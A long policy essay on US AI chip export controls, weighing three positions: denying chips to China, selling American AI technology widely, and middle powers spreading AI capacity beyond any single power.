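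Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, he called this "almost irrelevant" because the critical years would be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. Sullivan and Allen instead answer the charge that controls create a competitor by arguing that China had made chip independence a national priority by 2015, years before the controls, and would have pursued it anyway. Since the ambition predates the controls, they did not create it, but they may have affected how hard China pursued it.

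### Whose power, and over whom

Advocates of denying chips to rival states acknowledge that it concentrates power. Amodei openly prefers a world in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI. He doubts that equality with China would last, since China could devote more of its talent and capital to military uses and has a larger industrial base. China, an authoritarian state, might therefore end up as the only leading AI power.

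The advocates fear that outcome because AI could help a dictatorship keep power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who may refuse orders or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner argues that robotic forces and automated surveillance would remove this dependence and could make a regime permanent. He says he does not know which values are right, and prefers democracies because they can discover and correct their mistakes, not because he thinks American values are superior.

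In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes sharing the power among democracies through a coalition whose members trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are not yet democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards on issues such as AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

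American elections and courts limit what the US government can do, but mainly to protect Americans. A Malaysian data-centre operator cannot vote out the administration that refuses it a licence. A coalition could protect such buyers if its rules also bound the United States. In Amodei's version, every member keeps full authority over its own affairs, so the United States, as the largest supplier, could still change its policy.

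Amodei also says that he does not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, only military dominance. Chip controls cannot separate these uses, because the same processors can train a model for drug discovery or for military targeting. Chinese users could in principle get the benefits from American models instead, but Anthropic bars access from China. Since September 2025 it has barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world.

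Amodei concedes that AI could also let a democratic government get around its own constraints. A fleet of autonomous drones might obey an unlawful order that professional soldiers may refuse, and AI could infer the intimate details of every citizen's life from data that the government can already buy. He proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home, limits on the bulk purchase of personal data, and a right to AI assistance for anyone facing government action. He adds that companies are no safer than governments as sole guardians of the technology.

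The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified American networks through partners such as Palantir, which makes software that immigration authorities use to track down migrants. It warns that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy in the United States while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to protect democracy from foreign autocrats.

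This objection is more serious because the chip controls are already in force, while the protections Amodei wants are mostly proposals. If the United States gained a commanding lead and its own checks then failed, no other country would be strong enough to resist it. The United States still compares favourably with China because its courts and opposition parties can act against the government now, but the case for an American lead is much stronger if it comes with new safeguards.

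### Time for safety work

A lead might also give developers time to make AI safe. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither would dare to pause. A country can stay ahead by moving faster or by slowing its rival, but only slowing its rival leaves it more time for caution.

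Fewer competing countries would also make rules easier to enforce. Congress can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with a single law, but no authority can bind both American and Chinese companies. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could, because each side would have too much to gain by cheating if a few months' lead would be decisive.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and gains if they cannot get chips. Aschenbrenner also had a stake, since he was using his forecasts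 to raise an investment fund, as Lawfare noted in 2024. The test results don't depend on anyone's motives, but they apply to current models and don't show that an American company would use a two-year lead well.

Nothing in the export controls requires the United States to use its lead to slow down. American developers would still be racing each other, and each could lose customers by pausing. Amodei agrees with opponents of American safety laws that a country which slows down alone will be overtaken. A large lead weakens their objection, but only if politicians agree that it is large enough to give some of it up. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and Anthropic praises the way it reinforces itself. A government that values the lead for that reason will be reluctant to give up six months of it. Amodei admitted to ChinaTalk that the plan "may be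 futile".

Sullivan argues that safety does not slow a country down, because governments and companies adopt a technology faster when they trust it. That is true of ordinary reliability, which customers pay for, but a developer still has little reason to delay a profitable model because of a remote chance of catastrophe.

Arguing for a lead may also make the race worse. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes. If American officials say that whoever comes second will be left behind for good, Chinese officials have a strong reason to speed up. The controls would still limit what they could do, so the effect on safety depends on whether the chip shortage slows China more than the alarm speeds it up.

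### The danger over Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory, make most of the advanced chips that Washington withholds from China. If a war or blockade stopped production there, the United States would lose its main source of AI chips, while China would lose less than it once would have because export controls already keep it from freely buying the best ones. An attack might therefore narrow a gap in chip access that China could not close by trade.

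The controls remove one reason for China not to attack Taiwan, but several others remain. An attack would still hurt China badly. It spent more than $400 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than on any other import, including oil, and many of those chips come from Taiwan. It also couldn't simply capture the factories and keep them running, because they depend on machines, parts and maintenance from American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

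Aschenbrenner supports denial but describes the graver danger of war. He compares Taiwan's role in chipmaking to most of the world's uranium lying under Berlin in 1960. In 2024 he noted that forecasts of human-level AI and of China's readiness to invade Taiwan both pointed to about 2027. He also expects a country that is about to fall permanently behind to consider attacking its rival's data centres. He proposes that, once an American victory is certain, the United States offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would be most tempted to strike just before that point, and it would have to trust a promise that nobody could force Washington to keep.

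Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once it exists, but the danger Aschenbrenner describes arises while the advantage is still growing. Sullivan wants to deter an attack on Taiwan with large numbers of cheap drones and sensors, and to keep talking to Beijing. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to prevent a conflict. Drones would make an invasion harder and talks could prevent a misunderstanding, but neither would change what China stands to lose by waiting.

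China has not invaded Taiwan in the four years since the first controls. This is only weak evidence that denying China chips is safe, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones and Beijing has not yet faced a permanent defeat. The risk of an invasion would rise if the controls worked as well as their advocates hope.

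## The case for selling American AI technology widely

Advocates of wide sales also want the United States to lead in AI, but they measure the lead by how much of the world runs on American technology. They would sell chips, cloud computing and models to nearly every country outside a short list of adversaries, and some of them would sell China good chips too. They want foreign reliance on the United States to grow. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, put this bluntly on CNBC in July 2025, when he explained that selling China weaker Nvidia chips would get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". (A stack is the set of layers an AI service needs, from chips and software up to models and applications.)

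Officials use gentler language about friendly countries. William Kimmitt, who heads the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) urges the department to offer other countries an alternative to "AI sovereignty", meaning states' efforts to control some of the chips, data centres or models they rely on.

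People who want other countries to depend less on Washington also often call for broad access to chips. Both groups may welcome the same shipment to Brazil but hope for opposite results.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

*The AI Export Dilemma*, Sam Winter-Levy's December 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the American debate into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep the most important technology among a handful of close allies, because they think the danger of it spreading outweighs the gains from exports. Many are national security officials or expect AI to become far more powerful soon. Supporters of diffusion want American AI to become entrenched in foreign markets quickly. They are mainly businesses, along with analysts who expect powerful AI to take longer. Supporters of leverage would sell the technology but use the sales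 to get something from the buyer's government.

Two years later, the Trump administration pursues all three strategies, with different countries. Diffusion is its declared policy. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for exporting the full AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that countries the US did not supply would turn to its rivals.

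The United States still controls exports of the best chips and, since November 2026, their remote use by Chinese companies, but it has licensed sales of older chips. By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals.

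Washington uses its leverage mostly in agreements with individual governments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement that lets Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Why customers might stay

Most AI developers write their programs in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy calculations to libraries built on Nvidia's CUDA. CUDA is free, but programs written for it run only on Nvidia's chips. A developer who moves to Huawei's or AMD's processors can keep most of the top-level code, but the lower-level work is expensive. Engineers have to rewrite routines tuned for Nvidia hardware, find out why the same model runs more slowly or gives slightly different results, and learn new tools.

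Suppose switching from Nvidia to an equally good rival would cost a data-centre company $60 million, and its new chips would last five years. Ignoring interest, Nvidia can charge up to $12 million a year more than the rival before the company gains by leaving. That sum grows as the company writes more software for CUDA. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, the cost of switching lowers what a buyer could earn without American supply, so it also increases what Washington can demand. But a buyer who already pays Nvidia a high price has less to lose by leaving, and so has less reason to give in to the US government.

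Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, made lock-in central to his case against the controls. He told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI, and that the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would run the company until the board found a successor.

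The largest customers have already shown that they can at least partly move away from Nvidia. Google trains its models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. A telecoms firm in Jakarta doesn't have the engineers these companies have, so smaller buyers are probably more locked in. AI systems that write code may make switching easier for everyone, because rewriting and testing software is most of the cost.

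Models create much weaker ties than chips. A company that reaches a model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, and Nvidia's chips run Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as well as American ones. A country could therefore fill its data centres with American processors and use them mostly for Chinese AI. Selling the chips would still give Washington leverage over the hardware, but it would not spread the American "standards and values" that Kimmitt has in mind.

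### Revenue for research and markets for Huawei

Designing each generation of chips costs billions of dollars before any are sold. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes funding from technology companies, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for this. In its May 2025 paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, ITIF called the chip controls largely a failure and warned that lost foreign sales would leave less money for the next generation of products.

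Nvidia's accounts give this argument little support. In the year to January 2025, the company had revenue of $130.5 billion, about $17 billion of it from China. It spent $12.9 billion on research and development and made a profit of almost $73 billion. Nvidia could have lost every Chinese customer and doubled its research budget while remaining very profitable.

The argument that lost sales hurt research applies most strongly to the makers of chipmaking machines. Applied Materials, for example, earned 37% of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year. Yet ITIF supports restrictions on the most advanced machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It hopes that growth in friendly markets will make up for the toolmakers' losses.

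ITIF's other main worry is that buyers cut off from American chips will turn to Chinese suppliers. It expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60–70% of the cost. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that Huawei already sells phones and other devices throughout Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. AI services increasingly divide their work between such devices and data centres, so a company whose customers use Huawei equipment has some reason to choose Huawei's data-centre chips too. This matters little as long as American chips are much better, but if the gap closes, Brookings expects whole markets to switch to Huawei. It recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best, to reduce the incentive to close the gap.

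Neither piece gives an example of a foreign data centre that chose Huawei because it could not get American chips. Huawei also needs chips to export, and Chhabra estimates that output of the best Chinese chips in 2025 was a tiny fraction of the output of the best American-designed chips. Losing foreign markets was therefore mainly a danger for later years, and the size of that danger depended on how fast Chinese factories could grow.

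Because of that dependence, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends promoting American AI abroad while keeping chipmaking equipment from China, so that Chinese companies have less to offer in other countries. On this view, the two policies support each other as long as Washington denies the machines to China and sells the chips to everyone else.

### If AI spreads slowly

The value of a large share of foreign markets depends partly on how AI develops. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when nearly every industry can use it, as with steam power or electricity. Such technologies can take decades to produce large economic benefits. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that the first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1900 and didn't drive half of it until around 1920. Factory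 owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their work before the motors saved much money.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading such technologies through their economies, even if others invented them. He attributes American industrial leadership before the First World War largely to the wide use of machine tools and gives less weight to breakthroughs in a single industry, such as Germany's in chemicals. If AI follows the same course, a one- or two-year lead in the best models matters much less than Amodei supposes, and less than decades of use.

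The choice between denying access and selling widely therefore depends partly on a forecast of how AI will develop. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observe that people who want to spread American systems often assume that rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, while those who put invention first assume that copying is hard. *Diffuse and Democratize*, a Georgetown paper, warns that a policy committed wholly to fast or slow progress may waste scarce resources.

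Ding's theory is a good argument for adopting AI at home, but it offers less support for selling it abroad. A Brazilian factory that makes good use of American AI raises Brazil's productivity. The United States earns revenue from the sale, but it gains lasting influence only if the factory cannot easily change suppliers. If adoption takes decades, the lock-in has to last just as long, and Huawei has that time to improve its chips and software.

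### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, on the day the Action Plan appeared. It invites consortia of companies to offer complete packages, which American officials then promote to foreign governments and businesses. The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) lists the aims of extending American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, but does not mention reducing their dependence on the United States.

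Each package must cover five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. An American company must lead the consortium, and American manufacturing should normally account for at least 51% of the hardware's value. That standard is hard to meet with chips made in Taiwan, although the hardware layer also includes data-centre equipment and cloud services. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot take part, and packages cannot include their open-weight models, even if an American company would run them.

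A foreign company can supply most of the hardware, or a closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private), only in exceptional cases and only for its home country. For example, an approved package for France could include a French developer's closed model, but one for Morocco could not. Both packages could include a French open-weight model, as long as an American company deploys, secures and supports it. The program so far described allows some local production but does little to help partner countries sell their own hardware or closed models abroad.

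Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department chose 33 of them and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports. That same week the department's BIS began requiring licences for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries.

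*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chosen consortia get faster export-licence reviews, help from American diplomats and priority referrals for federal financing. They are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a contract, so the number of packages does not measure foreign demand. A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular deal. These companies need to supply only the layers that the customer wants.

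Advocates of exports disagree about what the program should do. Omaar wants it to help American companies sell abroad and fears that every AI export could end up having to go through it. CNAS would spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver by itself.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the Commerce Department for letting applicants choose the target markets, which risks subsidising deals that would have happened anyway. They would focus on countries that are undecided between Washington and Beijing, and on uses that are hard to abandon once adopted. They admit that this is difficult, because deals that need government help are the most likely to lack a sound business case, and undecided countries are the most eager to keep a Chinese option open.

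Winter-Levy and Tawil also suggest letting American companies compete for each foreign customer, to reassure the customer that it won't be locked in to a single vendor. This competition would protect the customer against high prices or a failing supplier, but not against restrictions from Washington, because all the bidders would be subject to the same export law. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from predictable export rules.

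### Access in exchange for safety rules

Some researchers would sell widely but attach conditions meant to make AI safer. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed an international version in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI developers and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together to stop non-members from undercutting the rules, mainly by denying them chips and cloud computing. Countries that joined would get access to compute, but would lose it if they broke the agreement.

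Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, has looked at how sellers could enforce such conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, gives cloud companies four tasks: secure the models and data they hold, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do, and cut off the ones that break the rules. In a January 2025 analysis for the research organisation RAND, Heim described the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to build an American-led AI ecosystem by offering access to chips in exchange for meeting security standards.

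Tao Burga would attach some of the conditions to the chips themselves. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, he proposes that BIS state when a restriction applies, with tighter limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse. Manufacturers would then have a reason to build chips that are harder to divert, and honest buyers in dozens of countries could avoid a blanket ban.

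A safety condition, such as a rule that a data centre must protect models from theft or check who rents its chips, reduces a risk that the sale itself creates. An ordinary political demand, such as one for lower tariffs or a vote at the United Nations, uses the buyer's need for the technology to get something unrelated. Even a condition with a real safety purpose can become a pretext, so it also matters whether the buyer knows the standard in advance, whether meeting it secures the sale, and whether the seller's own companies have to meet it.

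The Diffusion Rule mixed the two kinds of condition. It would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, but a company that met strict standards for physical and computer security could have bought as many as 320,000. A government could have doubled its country's allowance by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with US policy. The security standards concerned the chips themselves, but clean-energy policy has nothing to do with their theft or misuse.

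The rule that replaced it in November 2026 ties licences for the five newly restricted countries partly to their efforts against smuggling, which serves a safety purpose. It does worse on the other tests, because BIS has not said what level of enforcement would guarantee approval and American companies are largely exempt. Nvidia's August 2025 arrangement to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chips sold in China had no safety purpose, since a payment does nothing to stop misuse.

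Buyers have good reason to prefer fixed safety rules to open-ended bargaining. Clayton and colleagues found that a dominant supplier keeps more customers if it can commit to modest demands, and a published security standard could be such a commitment. O'Keefe's plan would go further by binding the United States to regulate its own developers. But the other members would still depend on American chips, and they could not punish the United States for breaking the agreement the way it could punish them.

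Enforcing the terms of a sale also conflicts with making the customer independent. India promised to use a Canadian-supplied reactor, which ran on American heavy water, only for peaceful purposes, and then used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A chip seller likewise has difficulty enforcing its terms after delivery, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. Renting out compute is therefore the safest way to spread it widely, but it also gives customers the least control.

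### When there are not enough chips

Selling chips widely may not increase the world's supply of compute, at least at first, because factories that make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory take years to build. While those factories are running at full capacity, sending a chip to one customer makes another wait. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the newer B300 carries 288. If all 879,868 chips that BIS approved for companies with Chinese ties were H200s, they would use as much memory as about 430,000 B300s.

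Nvidia said in 2025 that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. That may be true of orders it has already accepted, but the supply of each type of chip depends on production plans made months earlier. Foreign customers could also lose out. A large order from the Gulf could delay a smaller one from Kenya, so sales on purely commercial terms may spread compute less widely than the number of eligible countries suggests.

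Scarcity also weakens the argument that sales abroad fund research. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing one buyer costs it little, because another will take the chips. The main exception is a product designed for a single market, such as the H20, on which Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss when Washington restricted sales to China. Once supply catches up with demand, lost sales cost Nvidia money, but foreign orders no longer take chips from other buyers. The lock-in argument holds whether or not chips are scarce, provided that buyers are hard to win back.

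### China's own plans

Selling chips to China can keep it reliant on them only if Beijing allows it. ITIF's own figures show that China's effort to build a chip industry began long before the export controls, which ITIF blames for speeding it up. The Chinese government set up a semiconductor fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, another of 204 billion in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The larger third fund is consistent with ITIF's view that the controls added urgency, but the first two make it unlikely that China would have been content to keep importing chips if sales had continued.

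Beijing has since turned away chips it could have had. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Huang replied that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. A government willing to make its companies bear the cost of switching can break a lock-in that none of them would escape alone. Few governments have a home market large enough to try this, so the objection is strong against selling to China but much weaker against selling to Indonesia or Kenya.

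### Advice from the sellers

Many who recommend wide sales would profit from them. Nvidia sells the chips, ITIF takes money from technology companies, and Omaar's Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with ITIF. Anthropic's argument for denying access raises the same suspicion of self-interest.

Claims backed by a commercial interest need checking, and some of these are easier to check than others. Nvidia's published accounts were enough to cast doubt on the claim about research. It is harder to judge from outside whether customers are locked in to American technology, because only the customer knows what switching would cost, and a customer who wants a lower price has reason to make switching sound easy. The best evidence would be what smaller buyers choose when they receive a serious offer of Chinese chips and American ones are freely available.

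## The case for spreading AI capacity beyond any single power

Many governments that buy AI technology dislike both of Washington's options, which are to refuse them American chips or to make them dependent on those chips. They want enough countries to hold chips, tools and know-how that nobody can cut others off from a technology they need for defence, health care and economic growth. Middle powers and poorer countries make most of this case. Middle powers such as Japan, India and France, which have economic or diplomatic weight but are not leading AI producers, fear losing a technology they already use. Poorer countries have very little compute and complain that they never had a share.

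### The security argument

Once a country's power grid, hospitals and army rely on foreign AI, whoever controls the AI can disrupt them. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues observe in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) that few governments would let an adversary's technology run an electricity network or an emergency service. Military data analysed on a foreign company's cloud could also leak, and the company's home government may be able to demand the data.

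Governments now apply the same reasoning to friendly suppliers. They saw from American export controls how a country can lose access to a technology, and in June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its models for all users. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that a country dependent on foreign models and cloud services could remain formally sovereign but lose practical control of its infrastructure.

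According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, most of these governments seek guaranteed access to foreign models and hardware, plus some capacity of their own in case the guarantee fails, rather than full self-sufficiency. Officials call this goal "sovereign AI", but the memo suggests "AI agency" as a more accurate name because the aim is to be able to choose.

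Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, frames the argument around structural power. The British scholar Susan Strange used that term in the 1980s for the ability to set the framework in which others must act, as opposed to forcing them to do a particular thing. A country with many smartphones and good engineers may have plenty of AI users but no say in how companies build the systems or whether access continues. Ereli therefore argues that the inequality that matters is in who can produce AI, and that differences in who uses it are only symptoms.

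### The fairness argument

In many low-income countries only about 5% of people use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones, according to United Nations figures that Ereli cites. If AI raises productivity as much as its developers expect, countries that start late will fall further behind. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at a Shanghai conference in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

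Some advocates add that AI belongs partly to everyone because it draws on knowledge that people everywhere created. This argument is fairly good for models, which learned from the world's writing, but weaker for chips, which particular companies designed and made at great expense.

Ereli wants governments to treat compute partly as a global public good and supports a proposal by two writers at New America, an American think tank, for an "AI Gavi". Gavi pools donors' money to buy vaccines and has immunised nearly 900 million children in developing countries. A similar fund could pay for data centres that poor countries cannot afford. Unlike a vaccine, however, a data centre needs continued support after the donor has left, including electricity, maintenance, software updates and, within several years, new chips, so a country could receive its fair share of compute and remain as dependent on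 others as before.

The two arguments can also conflict. When chips are scarce, a rich middle power that stockpiles them for its own security leaves fewer for countries that have none.

### Four strategies for middle powers

In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the London research institute Chatham House sets out four ways for a middle power to gain more control over AI. The table summarises them.

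| Strategy | What the country does | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Foreign takeovers; picking the wrong niche |
| Align | Commits to American or Chinese technology in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, compute and purchasing with other countries | European Union | Members disagree, or all rely on the same foreign suppliers |
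| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries and keeps its own capacity for critical uses | Japan, Singapore | Higher costs; suspicion from every supplier |

In terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, hedging and sharing reduce the supplier's power by improving the buyer's alternatives. Specialising leaves that power unchanged but gives the buyer something to withhold in return. Aligning probably increases the supplier's power, because the buyer benefits more from the supply but gains no alternative to it.

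Chatham House accepts that aligning with one superpower is "a bet" and recommends precautions. The buyer should get a written agreement that guarantees access and states when the supplier may suspend it, employ people who can evaluate foreign systems, and keep the option to leave. The Emirates had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with, which many countries lack.

A country that specialises needs to keep hold of its successful companies. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. The think tank recommends that governments take the power to block such takeovers.

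A country that hedges against dependence on one supplier needs money in reserve, alternative contracts negotiated in advance, and purchasing rules that let it switch. Even then, it may be hedging only part of the technology. Japan, for example, develops its own language models but relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for compute.

### Pooled capacity

Tanner and colleagues conclude that self-sufficiency across all of AI is infeasible for almost any country. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies at each layer, from minerals to applications, then diversifies where it can and insists on being able to move its data and software elsewhere. Brookings, which published their report, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC. Those companies would lose business if countries became self-sufficient, but the conclusion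 hardly depends on their funding, since even the United States cannot make a leading chip alone.

Brookings' September paper proposes a joint programme for Europe, Japan and South Korea. They would share whatever requires scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, and each country would build its own applications. The paper advises them to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the technology and under which country's law, and may therefore reject a cheaper Chinese or American product.

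The European Union's programme shows how hard it is to compete on size. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The total is about 5% of the $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Brookings does not expect the first sites to open until around mid-2028.

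Public purchasing offers more money. EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public funding for the gigafactories. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them, which is how early customers helped Airbus, the European aircraft maker, grow. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European cloud, had little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

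Pooling protects models and data much better than it protects the supply of chips. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing AI for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, all subject to American export law. Brookings suggests shared stockpiles and support for chipmakers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, but admits these would not close the gap.

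Washington might also object to a middle-power pool. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that works on secure supply chains for AI. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell partners they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power pool. The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

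### Supplies to withhold in return

A country that controls something the United States needs might deter a cut-off by threatening one of its own. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), recommends keeping such leverage within alliances as a deterrent and not using it routinely. Stanford FSI lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, a large market and valuable local data as possible sources of leverage. It adds that a threat may work only once, because the other side then looks for new suppliers.

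ASML ought to be the best such asset any middle power has. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over the company's sales to China. The American officials gave several reasons for not applying the US foreign direct product rule to Dutch machines sooner, chiefly the value of good relations with allies, but none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

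Dylan, who formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, attributes this to ASML's own dependence on the United States. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the company's most advanced machines, so a Dutch embargo would have invited an American one that could cripple ASML. Dylan argues that a country has real leverage only if the stronger power cannot easily replace the supply, would lose more than the country would if the supply stopped, and could not win by escalating. The second and third conditions rule out most middle powers.

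This is only one case, and the Dutch never made the threat. Brookings argues that middle powers should not make such threats at all, because mutual dependence already gives both sides a reason to hold back. But the American officials told Dylan they wished they had pushed the Dutch harder, so that restraint is hard to count on.

### What buyer governments have chosen

The EU is pursuing both independence and alliance. In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would have public bodies weigh factors other than price when they buy cloud and AI systems. Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases. Later that month, the EU joined Pax Silica, which France had at first opposed.

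India is following a similar course. Its $1.25 billion programme supports Indian models and aims to bring AI to people outside the big cities, according to Chatham House. In February 2026 India hosted an international AI summit and joined Pax Silica, which Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes as part of a wider technology partnership with Washington.

Many African and Latin American governments have sought a voice through bodies that China sponsors. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution linking AI with development and national sovereignty. A group of 80 countries and UN entities, led jointly by China and Zambia, put it forward (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Ten are African, including South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya (AI Central, *China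 Plants The Flag*, 2026). The Latin American founders include Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Togo, Tanzania and Vietnam were among those that signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026).

Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were founding members of the Chinese-led WAICO, and were still buying American chips when they joined. Four months later, BIS introduced new chip licences for five countries, including these three, to curb smuggling. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. Joining commits a country to much less than choosing a supplier does, so WAICO's membership is better evidence that these governments want a say than that they have chosen China.

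### China against monopoly, and China's own controls

China has made the fullest official case against concentrated control. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, as well as exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good".

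In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech he gave the day after WAICO was founded, President Xi (2026) warned against "overstretching the national security concept" and against a new historical injustice towards developing countries. He promised them 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

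He did not promise any chips. According to ANSI's summary, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the 2025 plan calls for help with data centres and technology transfer. A July 2026 plan mentions better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But 1,000 training places a year is a small start for the whole developing world, and *From innovation to deployment*, an academic critique, finds that the 2025 plan's promises of inclusion lack operational substance.

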